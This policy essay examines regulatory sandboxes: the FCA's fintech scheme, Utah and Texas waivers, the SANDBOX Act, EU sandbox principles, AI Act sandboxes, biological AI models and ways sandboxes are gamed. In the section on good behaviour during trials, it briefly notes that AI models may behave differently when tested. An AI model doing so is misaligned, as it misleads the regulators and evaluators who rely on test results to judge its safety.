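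The FCA tailors the safeguards to each test. In the scheme's first year, it required some firms to hold extra capital or to let specialists try to break into their systems. It also had qualified advisers check automated financial advice. Similarly, an adviser could read every recommendation from the debt software before the customer sees it, and later check only one in five. Customers who knowingly join a test should be told what it involves and what compensation they can claim, including if the firm fails. The start-up remains liable to them throughout.

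The start-up also needs a restricted authorisation, for which it applies separately, and should be ready to begin the test within three months of receiving one. The plan should specify what would stop the test. For example, the start-up might have to turn away new customers and pass existing ones to a human adviser as soon as the adviser finds harmful errors in more than two of any 100 recommendations. A promise to stop "if problems arise" is much weaker, because everyone involved will by then have spent months trying to make the project work and may be reluctant to end it.

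After about six months of testing, the start-up has three months to submit a final report. If the test went well, the start-up applies to have the restrictions on its authorisation lifted. The process takes a little over a year, not counting the wait for authorisation.

### What the regulator learns

*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) distinguishes business learning, which helps the firm develop its product, from regulatory learning, which helps the authority understand the technology and the rules. The FCA's procedure is much more specific about business learning. The firm writes the final report, and the published steps don't require the FCA to write its own exit report or respond to the firm's findings about a rule. In *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned* (2017), the FCA promised to use what it had learned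 in policymaking and supervision, but set no deadline.

A regulator could improve on this with little extra work by recording, for each test, which rule caused difficulty, what the test showed about that rule, who has the power to change it, and when they must reply. If the debt software failed only because a rule required a signature on paper, the entry would be short and useful. The record should include failed tests, since they may show that a rule is working as intended.

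Longo and colleagues warn that authorities may lack the people, expertise and equipment to guide sandbox participants properly, which also limits how many projects they can admit.

### Guidance or waiver

Ponce Solé explains that some sandboxes leave the law unchanged and give firms better or more personal guidance on how to comply, while others exempt firms from particular requirements. The FCA does both. An informal steer is its early view on a regulatory question, which it may later change and which the firm follows at its own risk. Individual guidance explains how the FCA would interpret its rules for a specific test. Only a waiver or modification changes what a rule requires.

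Governments use the word "sandbox" for supervised live testing, advisory programmes and statutory exemptions, so readers can learn little about a scheme from the name. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026), a study of financial technology in Europe, therefore separates supervised live testing from the other two. It counts only eleven sandboxes in the thirty countries of the EU and the European Economic Area.

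The choice also determines what the regulator can learn from a test. If the debt start-up follows every rule with the FCA's guidance, the FCA may learn that a rule is unclear or expensive to follow, but not what would happen without it. The FCA can learn that from a waiver if someone measures the harm as well as the savings, but customers lose the rule's protection during the test.

American schemes for AI rely mainly on waivers. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which can reduce penalties or give a company time to correct a breach. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

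The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, allows much longer tests. Participants report every quarter, and the state attorney general cannot punish them for breaking a requirement the state has waived. The state cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the ban on developing AI to incite people to harm themselves.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal rules. The office would pass each request to the agency responsible for the rule. An agency that missed its deadline would count as having no objection, and the office could overturn a refusal on appeal.

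| Scheme | First waiver | Renewal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 12 months | Once, for 12 months | In force since May 2024; in 2025 legislators moved the Act's own expiry date from May 2025 to July 2027 |
| Texas | Up to 36 months | For good cause, with no fixed limit | In force since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | 2 years | Up to four times, so 10 years in all | Bill introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs |

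Utah's limits come closest to a trial, since a company has two years at most and the programme itself needs a vote to continue. A ten-year waiver is hard to call a test, because a company will have shown most of what it can about a product in the first two years, and by the tenth it will have built its business on the exemption. The bill's treatment of late agencies adds to the problem, because an understaffed agency is the most likely to miss a deadline and would also be badly placed to supervise the waiver that followed.

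### What the British evidence measures

The best-known study of the FCA's scheme, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2020), measures how entry affected firms' fundraising. The FCA admitted firms in rounds at the time, so the study could compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change at firms that had not entered. Firms from later rounds are an especially useful comparison because the FCA eventually chose them too. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. The second figure is relative, so a firm with a 10% chance of finding investors would have had a 15% chance after entering.

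The researchers attribute the result to investors knowing more about sandbox firms and to those firms facing lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. Ponce Solé also observes that proof of passing a sandbox's tests can help a company find finance. The study is good evidence that the scheme helped its participants, but a firm may apply just when it is preparing to look for investors, and comparing it with later entrants would not remove the effect of that timing.

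The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, which promotes Britain as a financial centre, cites the same percentages, from an unnamed independent study, as proof of a structural advantage. The percentages may well show an advantage for the firms, but investors look for growth, and a product can grow while it harms people. Suppose the debt software steered customers towards lenders that paid the start-up a commission. The start-up's revenue would rise and it might attract more investment, which would improve the fundraising figures. To find out whether sandbox products are safer, a researcher would have to compare complaints, refunds and customers' debts a year later with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

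The study also cannot show that the sandbox led to better rules. Firms inside and outside the sandbox were subject to broadly the same law. If a test led the FCA to improve a general rule, the change would have helped both groups, so comparing them would miss the benefit.

### The EU's common principles

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation asks member states to set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, participants' liability, intellectual property, confidential information and an exit strategy for bringing the product to market. National authorities should have procedures for suspending or ending tests that fail or could cause harm. Governments would agree how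 to divide responsibility for tests that cross a border. The recommendation also includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes.

The recommendation is not binding. It is meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the Commission press release reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026). The AI Act has its own sandbox procedure.

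The Commission had proposed the recommendation on 9 September, together with a European Innovation Act. All the provisions on sandboxes are in the recommendation. The proposed Act would create a common method for valuing patents and other intellectual property, a digital marketplace for them, and a standard procedure for public bodies that buy research and development. The Commission expects the intellectual property measures to make an extra €10.2 billion a year in finance available.

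In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the recommendation as more than administrative coordination, calling it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". Evidence from several sandboxes could support such simplification. If regulators in six countries each found through their sandboxes that the same reporting duty delayed products and protected nobody, the case for dropping it would be much stronger than a complaint from industry. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* states firmly that sandboxes are not a means of deregulation, but a rule can be simplified while keeping its protection.

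Simplifying rules from the bottom up depends on the authorities collecting comparable evidence. Six national reports that define "delay" differently would be hard to combine, so the guidance on results may prove the most valuable part of the text. A member state can waive its own laws for a test, but it cannot suspend EU law unless EU law allows it. When an EU rule is the obstacle, the EU itself still has to simplify it.

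### Biological products and the limit of recall

Sandboxes for biological products already exist. In 2025 Britain's Food Standards Agency and its Scottish counterpart opened a two-year sandbox for cell-cultivated products, which are foods grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering the animal. The agencies are using discussions with the eight companies that joined to decide what safety evidence to ask for, and have committed to completing full safety assessments of two products. It is a guidance sandbox, and companies still need authorisation before they can sell anything.

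The EU is adding a regulatory sandbox for medicines. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, expected the European Parliament to approve the EU's pharmaceutical reform in late November, with sandboxes among the first provisions to apply. He advises small biotechnology companies to bring a regulatory problem rather than a business complaint. The European Medicines Agency will draft a plan that justifies each adaptation of the rules and sets out a timeframe and how to generate evidence. It will then make a recommendation to the Commission, which decides whether to establish the sandbox. One advantage over the FCA's arrangement is that the agency that designs a test doesn't also approve it.

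Cultivated meat suits a sandbox because the effects of a mistake stay small. The cells cannot survive outside the laboratory or factory, and a company can destroy a bad batch. New gene synthesis screening software would suit one too. A firm could run it alongside its current software for six months, on real orders and disguised test orders. The current software would still decide what the firm ships, so errors in the new software would not cause the firm to ship dangerous DNA.

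In the debt test, limiting the number of customers also limits the worst possible loss, but when a biological AI model is released for testing, limiting the number of participants only makes the worst case less likely. Suppose a developer gives 50 laboratories the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of leaking them during the test, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. With ten laboratories it falls to about 10%, but a leak would be just as bad.

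The other usual safeguards fail in the same way. Suspending a test cannot bring back leaked copies. Compensation works only if the firm or its insurer can pay for the loss, and no start-up could cover the losses from an epidemic. A published sequence for a dangerous virus and an organism that can reproduce outside the laboratory raise the same difficulty.

A sandbox can still test such a model if the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets approved researchers send requests to the model. The authority can then inspect the records and have access cut off within minutes. Cutting off access doesn't take back designs that researchers have already received, so the sandbox plan should restrict the test to harmless stand-in tasks or have a specialist check each design before release to the researcher. The plan should also rule out waivers of gene synthesis screening and laboratory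 containment, since those safeguards would remain if a dangerous design got through.

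## The regulatory sandboxes of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or diagnoses disease. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The sandboxes help developers of AI systems comply with the Act, so they resemble the guidance in the FCA's scheme more than the waivers in Utah and Texas.

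### Who has to open one, and when

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI moved the original sandbox deadline of 2 August 2026 back a year and also postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore puts the Act's full effect in 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

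The sandboxes and the Annex III duties were originally due on the same day, so a firm could have been bound by the duties before it could get guidance on them. Since the delay, sandboxes must open four months before the duties apply. That is still tight, because an authority has three months to answer an application. A firm that applies on 2 August 2027 could wait until early November for an answer and have only a month left before the duties apply.

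Countries can share a sandbox or add regional ones, and the European Data Protection Supervisor can open one for the EU's own institutions. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, run an EU-level sandbox for systems that it alone supervises. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National sandboxes are for systems under national supervision, so a company that builds a chatbot on its own model will have no sandbox to apply to unless the AI Office opens one. Smaller firms get priority in the EU-level sandbox, although few of them train general-purpose models.

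### The plan and the protection from fines

Suppose a start-up is developing software that identifies infections from the DNA in a patient's blood sample. Article 57 requires it to agree a sandbox plan with the authority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, listed the plan's minimum contents, which include an end date, the objectives, the legal requirements the project will examine, and, where necessary, safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. If the start-up also wants to test the software on real patients, the plan for that test becomes part of the sandbox plan.

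The authority must make sure that the start-up deals with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If nothing effective can be done, the authority can suspend the test or end the start-up's participation, and must inform the AI Office. The Act sets no numerical threshold for stopping a test, so the plan should include one. For instance, the start-up might have to stop if its software misses more than two of any 100 infections that the hospital's ordinary test finds.

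Participants remain liable for damage to other people. However, if a participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on it.

This protection is worth less than it first appears. Article 2(8) already excludes most research, testing and development from the Act until a product is launched. The exception is testing in real-world conditions, so there may be little else to fine a firm for before launch. The possible fine is also modest for a small firm. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so the start-up, with a turnover of €4 million, would risk at most €120,000. Data protection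 fines can reach €20 million even for a small firm, so involving the data protection authority could matter far more.

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes a fear among firms that sandboxes do not protect participants from penalties under other laws, such as the Medical Device Regulation. Before it signs the plan, the start-up should therefore ask which authorities will take part and which laws each will cover.

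### Reusing personal data

Article 59, which the Omnibus left unchanged, comes closest to a waiver. Data protection law restricts the use of personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. In a sandbox, a firm can reuse such data to develop an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in one of several fields, including public health, the environment and transport safety. This might let the start-up train its software on samples that a hospital took to treat patients.

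The start-up may use the data only if it needs them to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them when its participation or the retention period ends. It cannot share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside the sandbox, and its processing must not lead to decisions that affect the patients. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

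These conditions contain most of the possible harm, since a hospital record that has not leaked can still be deleted. But Article 59 relaxes data protection law to make AI development easier, and it does not require anyone to compare patients' privacy under the relaxed and ordinary rules.

### Testing in the real world

A firm can also test a high-risk system on real users without joining a sandbox. Article 60 originally allowed this only for the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to AI covered by many product safety laws, including those on medical devices. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The diagnostic start-up can now use Article 60, but it must still follow medical law on trials with patients.

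The start-up submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out approval by silence. Cruz's bill has a similar rule. The test can last up to six months, and the start-up can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

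Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent after learning about the test's purpose, its length and their rights. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. In the diagnostic test, a doctor could wait for the ordinary laboratory result before treating anyone.

The new Article 60a covers AI in products such as cars, aircraft, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery. Each member state can choose whether to allow these tests. If it does, it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the developer to agree a testing plan with the authority. The rules on consent also apply, as does the limit of six months, which can be extended by another six.

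Article 60a does not carry over the requirement that outputs be reversible. The omission is understandable, because a car's braking cannot be undone after a collision. Instead, each framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which leaves governments much more room for judgment. This approach would be a poor model for tests in biology, where reversibility is the most important safeguard.

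### The detailed rules of November 2026

As amended, Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt common rules for all these sandboxes to avoid fragmentation across the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). The Commission adopted the rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. The regulation's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), explain how selection, fees, appeals and reports should work.

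Authorities weigh several selection criteria:

- whether the project faces a real regulatory or practical difficulty;
- how much the authority and the wider sector would learn from it;
- its benefit to the public and its contribution to EU policy;
- how mature the proposal is, given the authority's capacity;
- how innovative the system is, including any new way of meeting legal requirements.

The draft also listed economic viability as a criterion, but the final recitals omit it. This is an improvement, because a project can expose a badly written rule even if the product never makes money. An authority can add its own criteria if it can justify them, and it can temporarily focus on certain sectors. Common criteria and shared templates should make it harder for firms to shop around for the laxest sandbox.

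Small firms and public bodies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs that the authority must announce in advance. The authority can charge other firms no more than the actual cost. Applicants can appeal, for example against a finding that they are ineligible, and have the right to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons. However, an appeal may take too long to help a start-up with only six months of funding left.

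The Act sets no maximum length for a sandbox project. Article 58 ties the length of participation to the project's complexity and scale and lets the authority extend it. The European Commission's draft added two factors, the authority's resources and whether the project covers all or part of the conformity assessment, in which a developer shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. Every plan needs an end date, but repeated extensions could turn a test into a long-term arrangement. A limit like Utah's, which allows at most one renewal, would have been safer.

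### What a participant has when it leaves

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the participant did, the results and the lessons. At the participant's request, it also provides written proof of the activities completed successfully. Having the authority write the report is better than the FCA's published procedure, in which the firm writes the final report.

Neither document gives a presumption of conformity, which in EU product law means that authorities treat a product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A developer can gain that presumption by following official technical standards. The recitals of the final regulation add that leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to put the system on the market. Authorities and the independent bodies that assess products must nevertheless take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to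 a reasonable extent.

This makes a sandbox less attractive, particularly for a company that has spent a year in one. But a presumption would be worse, because an authority that has coached a developer for months may not be the best judge of whether the product is safe, and its misjudgments would be accepted wherever the product is sold in the EU.

The secrecy of exit reports is harder to defend. Article 57, in the text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, allows publication only if the participant and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, need the participant's agreement to read the report. Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some details, but these rules let a participant withhold the whole report.

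Publishing reports only with participants' consent is also likely to distort the record. If ten of 20 projects solve their legal problem, and nine of the successful participants but only two of the others agree to publication, the 11 published reports will show a success rate of 82%, although the true rate is 50%. The failures are often more useful to a legislator, because they may show which duties a competent firm could not meet even with help. A better rule would require a short version of every report to be published, covering the legal question, the result and the reason for any failure, with trade secrets removed.

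Annual reports partly fill this gap. Each authority must report to the AI Office and the Board on incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act, and must publish the report or a summary. Because participants cannot veto these reports, the reports are the best way to use lessons from a sandbox to improve the law, provided that authorities describe failed projects in enough detail.

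The Board and the Commission will evaluate the sandboxes and may use an independent body to do so. The recitals cover the sandboxes' impact, processes and governance but set no measure of success, so the evaluators could end up counting participants and satisfied firms.

### Progress so far

As of December 2026, most of the work remains to be done. The number of working sandboxes depends on the definition, because governments use the name for pilots and for data protection schemes that admit AI firms, as well as for sandboxes under Article 57. The AI Office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes. According to the Omnibus's recitals, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities have caused difficulties with the Act as a whole, and a country without an authority cannot open a sandbox. The final rules encourage countries to run pilots in the meantime.

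Spain created the first of these sandboxes by decree in November 2023, almost nine months before the Act entered into force. In 2025 it admitted 12 high-risk systems, in fields including biometrics, employment and medical diagnosis. The main public result was 16 guides from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. The guides help many more firms than the 12 that took part. They explain how to carry out the Act's duties, but the sandbox could not have shown whether those duties prevent harm, because its 12 systems were varied and it had no comparison group.

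Before Germany set up a sandbox under the Act, the federal network agency, the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry ran a joint pilot to find out what it would need, according to the Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen (2026). Including the data protection commissioner from the start was sensible, because a participant's protection depends heavily on which authorities take part.

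The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also notes that the Commission has not finished the single website it must build for firms to find information about all the sandboxes and contact them. Until the website works well, a small firm will find it difficult to compare what 27 countries offer.

### Help with the rules, or a test of the rules?

Article 57 lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of the sandboxes. Like the FCA's tests under guidance, the sandboxes can show what it costs to comply with a duty and where the duty is unclear, but not what would happen without the duty.

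To find that out, an authority would have to suspend the duty for some developers. For example, it might take 200 similar low-stakes systems, exempt half of them from one documentation requirement for a year, and count the errors that reach users. Article 57 does not give authorities that power. The EU is less cautious elsewhere. The Brussels Times reports that the general principles for sandboxes agreed on 4 December 2026 allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The AI Act's sandboxes could contribute only indirectly to the simplification that Divissenko describes, through recommendations that the Commission is free to ignore.

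The Act does have deadlines, but few of them end anything.

| Part of the Act | Time limit | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox project | The end date in the plan, which the authority can extend | The project ends |
| Real-world test outside a sandbox | Six months, with up to six more | The test ends |
| Commission's delegated powers | Five years | The powers continue, by tacit renewal |
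| Reviews under Article 112 | Yearly for some lists; larger reviews from 2028 | The rules stay as they are |
| Duties on developers | None | The duties continue |

Article 112 contains review clauses. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must report by 2 August 2028 on matters such as whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must then repeat both reports every four years. The Commission proposes amendments where it thinks they are appropriate.

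The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties without moving these dates. Under the original timetable, the 2029 review could have drawn on three years of experience with the Annex III duties and two with the duties on products. It will now have 20 and 12 months of experience to draw on, respectively. These periods are too short by the timetable used earlier to set the length of a temporary rule. The first full review may describe how firms prepared for the Act rather than what it achieved.

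The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) instead describes the Act as "a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning" and considers it less stable as a result. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* also describes the Act's governance as experimental. Recent events give this reading some support, because legislators rewrote parts of the Act before its main duties applied. They added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They also told the Commission to decide by August 2027 where product safety laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties under the Act.

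These changes make the Act unstable but not experimental in the sense used here, because nobody tried the old duties on a limited group, measured the effects and then revised them. The reasons given in the Omnibus's recitals are late standards, complaints about cost and, for the new ban, the spread of so-called nudification apps, not sandbox results. Firms therefore face much of the uncertainty of an experimental law without legislators gaining much of the knowledge that would justify it.

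The Omnibus weakens one argument for sunset clauses, that legislators leave permanent laws unchanged. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the European Union published the final text in July 2026, eight months later. But the legislators had a deadline, because the high-risk duties were about to begin. Once those duties are in force, legislators will have no similar deadline for reconsidering them.

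### Could a biological AI model enter?

A developer who wants to put a biological AI model into one of these sandboxes must first establish that the Act applies. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that releases a DNA model only for research is therefore outside the Act, however dangerous the model is. It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that sells a similar model to drug developers, because the customers do research but the company is running a business. The European Commission has promised to prioritise guidance on how the research exemptions apply to work such as preclinical research on medicines.

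The second hurdle is that the sandboxes admit AI systems but not models on their own. Under the Act, a model becomes a system when a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. For example, a developer can enter a website where customers use a model to design proteins, but not the model's weights alone.

That website's developer would still have a weak application. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers the design of proteins, viruses or DNA, so the system would not normally be high-risk and its developer would have few duties to clarify in a sandbox. The developer could argue that the system's classification is uncertain and that the authority would learn a great deal. The authority might agree, but it could settle the question with a letter of guidance instead of a year of supervised testing.

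The rules on general-purpose models do not fill the gap. They apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the signs of such a model are training that took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2, which the US-based Arc Institute trained on DNA from across the tree of life, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about 20 times the threshold. But it generates DNA, so it would probably not count as general-purpose. The guidelines leave room for exceptions, and a developer that combined such a model with a chatbot could well be covered.

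The classification matters because the Act's strongest duties on dangerous capabilities apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer of a large chatbot with some knowledge of virology must therefore make this assessment, while the developer of a specialised model that is much better at designing viral proteins may not have to. Bloomfield's group avoided this problem by defining its class of models by the biological data used to train them.

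| Product | Likely treatment under the Act | Access to a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| DNA model released only for research | Outside the Act | No |
| Commercial website for designing proteins | AI system, not normally high-risk | Possible, but the case is weak |
| Software that diagnoses infections from DNA | High-risk if medical device law requires an outside assessment | Yes, and a good candidate |
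| Chatbot built on its developer's own general-purpose model | AI system supervised by the AI Office | Only if the AI Office opens a sandbox |
| General-purpose model on its own | Separate duties for models | No |

A national authority that admitted a protein design tool would need help, because an agency that usually deals with telecoms or consumer products is unlikely to employ specialists in pathogens. Under the final rules, authorities are to involve other regulators when a project raises issues in those regulators' fields. The plan for this project should require a biosafety authority to agree before the project starts.

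The Commission cannot close the gap in classification by itself. It can add uses to the high-risk list through delegated acts, but only within the eight existing areas, and it cannot change the definition of a general-purpose model. Adding biological design as a new area would take an ordinary amendment by Parliament and the Council. The first report that must consider new areas is due in August 2028. The sandboxes are unlikely to provide much evidence for it, because developers of the tools most relevant to biological misuse have the least reason to apply to join them.

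## How sandboxes and pilots are gamed, and what counters it

The developers with the riskiest biology tools have little reason to apply to an EU sandbox, and the same problem affects trials in general. The people who take part in a trial, run it or argue about it usually care how it turns out, and each controls some of the evidence. Gaming means changing what a trial appears to show without making the product safer or the rule better. It isn't always deliberate, since a start-up may enter its most polished product simply because it wants the test to go well.

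### Who gets in

A firm with several products gains by entering only the safest one in a sandbox, because it gets a good result and regulators don't see the riskier products. Since entry is voluntary, firms with safer products are also more likely to take part. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of ten years of financial sandboxes, Allen (2025) points out that regulators learn nothing from sandboxes about firms that claim the law does not cover them. In biology, those firms would include some sellers of protein design tools, whom legislators particularly need to know about.

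Regulators, too, often favour applicants who would probably have done well anyway, because officials look good when participants succeed and bad when a test harms someone. Spain admitted 12 of 44 applicants to its AI sandbox and gave innovation or technical complexity a weight of 20% in the scoring, according to *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025). Regulators are not trained to judge innovation, and Knight and Mitchell warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes may be unfair to participants' competitors. But Spain's officials also chose a varied group of high-risk systems to learn about many sectors, and a requirement to include risky systems would prevent regulators from filling a sandbox with safe ones.

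An invented example shows how much selection can distort the results. A market has 1,000 AI products. 800 are low-risk, and 1% of these seriously harm a customer within a year. The other 200 are high-risk, and 16% of these cause such harm. The makers of 200 products apply to a sandbox, but makers of high-risk products tend to avoid inspection. The authority has 40 places and gives them all to low-risk products. For simplicity, supervision makes no product safer.

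| Group | Low-risk products | High-risk products | Expected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 800 | 200 | 4% |
| Applicants | 180 | 20 | 2.5% |
| The authority's 40 choices | 40 | 0 | 1% |
| 40 applicants drawn by lottery | 36 on average | 4 on average | 2.5% |

The sandbox's expected harm rate is 1%, a quarter of the market's, and there is about a two-in-three chance (0.99<sup>40</sup>) that none of its 40 products harms anyone. Legislators who assumed the 1% rate applied to the whole market and relaxed the rules for everyone would expect ten harmful products and get at least 40.

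A lottery among the applicants would close only half the gap, because most makers of high-risk products never applied. The authority could instead reserve 20 places for each risk class and weight the results by each class's share of the market: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%. This estimate is right only if the high-risk products that entered resemble those that stayed out, which is doubtful.

An evaluator can detect this kind of selection by comparing participants with refused applicants and the rest of the market before the tests begin. If participants already had fewer complaints per customer, a low harm rate during the test is weak evidence that the sandbox made anything safer.

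### Shopping for a lenient authority

In 2025, Ahern predicted that developers would engage in "sandbox arbitrage", comparing the national AI sandboxes and applying to the one that looks easiest. An authority might attract them because its officials know less about the technology or have a reputation for being "pro-tech". Spain's was the only sandbox of its kind in operation at the time, and there is still little experience to check the prediction against. But developers do have an incentive to do this, because the AI Act aims for participation to have the same legal effects in every member state. An exit report from a lenient authority could therefore count for as much as one from a strict authority.

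Governments have their own reasons to be lenient. A sandbox signals that a country welcomes business, and Allen warns that firms may take it as a promise that the government will put their innovation ahead of full enforcement. More than 50 countries have followed Britain in setting one up. As more do, having a sandbox attracts less attention, and a government that wants to stand out may be tempted to offer more lenient terms.

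Ahern also says that competition between authorities can be healthy. Firms may prefer a country because it decides quickly or gives them one contact instead of a dozen regulators, neither of which lowers protection. An unusually large number of applications therefore does not prove that an authority is lax, but it is suspicious if the authority also sets fewer safeguards than others do for similar products, rarely stops a test, and approves firms whose products later cause more incidents.

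The usual remedy is a common set of minimum terms. The EU's detailed rules of November 2026 provide shared criteria and templates, but they cannot make all officials equally careful when reading test results. Authorities could also share a register of applications, which would show when a firm refused in one country tries another. Joint sandboxes would leave firms with fewer authorities to choose from, but they are hard to run. Allen reports that an international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first round of cross-border tests. Nine passed assessment, two firms reached live testing, and there had been no second round when she wrote.

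### Admission as a mark of approval

A firm can benefit from admission to a sandbox before it has tested anything. Allen notes that the British study linking sandbox entry to better fundraising did not rule out that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Researchers could check this by comparing participants that completed their tests with firms that won a place but never began testing. The FCA had nine such firms in its first year. If both groups raised money equally easily, investors were probably not responding to the test results.

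Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call the wider problem "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing: a regulator makes a company's products seem less risky by going through the motions of assessing and reducing risk. They argue that the design of sandboxes encourages this. A test on a few selected customers cannot show what happens when the whole market uses a product, and outsiders cannot follow the dialogue between firm and regulator. By the end of the test, officials have helped to shape the product, so they cannot judge it independently.

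A trial at one firm cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only when a whole industry adopts the same tool. Suppose a new screening tool catches 99% of dangerous test orders at one gene synthesis firm. If every firm then switches to that tool, anyone who finds a dangerous sequence it misses can order that sequence anywhere, whereas today another firm's tool might catch it.

Brown and Piroska relied on public documents and secondary sources because the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. Their argument is about the scheme's design, and they do not show that products from the sandbox did more harm than others. Defenders such as the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, reply that controlled testing can identify and reduce risks. That is a good answer for faults that appear on a small scale, such as wrong advice about debts, but not for faults that appear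 only once a product is widely used.

Regulators can limit riskwashing by controlling how firms advertise their participation. Firms that mention the sandbox should have to state what they tested, on how many people, and what the test could not show. Luxembourg seems to be taking the opposite approach. Its planned AI sandbox will provide "an assurance of compliance" without certifying systems, which Ahern considers pragmatic, but few customers will know the difference between an assurance and a certificate.

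### Good behaviour and missing failures

During a trial, a firm can put its best staff on the product, answer complaints within the hour and postpone aggressive selling until the supervisors have gone. AI models may also behave differently when tested, so a sandbox result may not carry over to ordinary use. A jump in errors or complaints per user soon after the test ends is a sign of either problem. The sandbox plan should therefore require the firm to keep reporting for perhaps a year after exit, with unannounced checks during and after the test. The evaluator should compare similar users in the two periods, because volunteers in a test may be more forgiving or more skilled than later customers.

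Failures are easier to hide than bad behaviour because silence may suit both sides, sparing the firm embarrassment and making the authority's record look better. In the EU, the participant can prevent publication of its exit report by refusing consent. Ranchordas and Vinci (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, found secrecy even about how tests begin in Sperimentazione Italia, a national sandbox open to many sectors. The Italian government had announced two projects, driverless buses in Turin and delivery robots in Milan, but had not published the documents that authorised them. Ranchordas and Vinci accept that firms have legitimate secrets, but argue that this much secrecy may keep regulators from learning from existing experiments.

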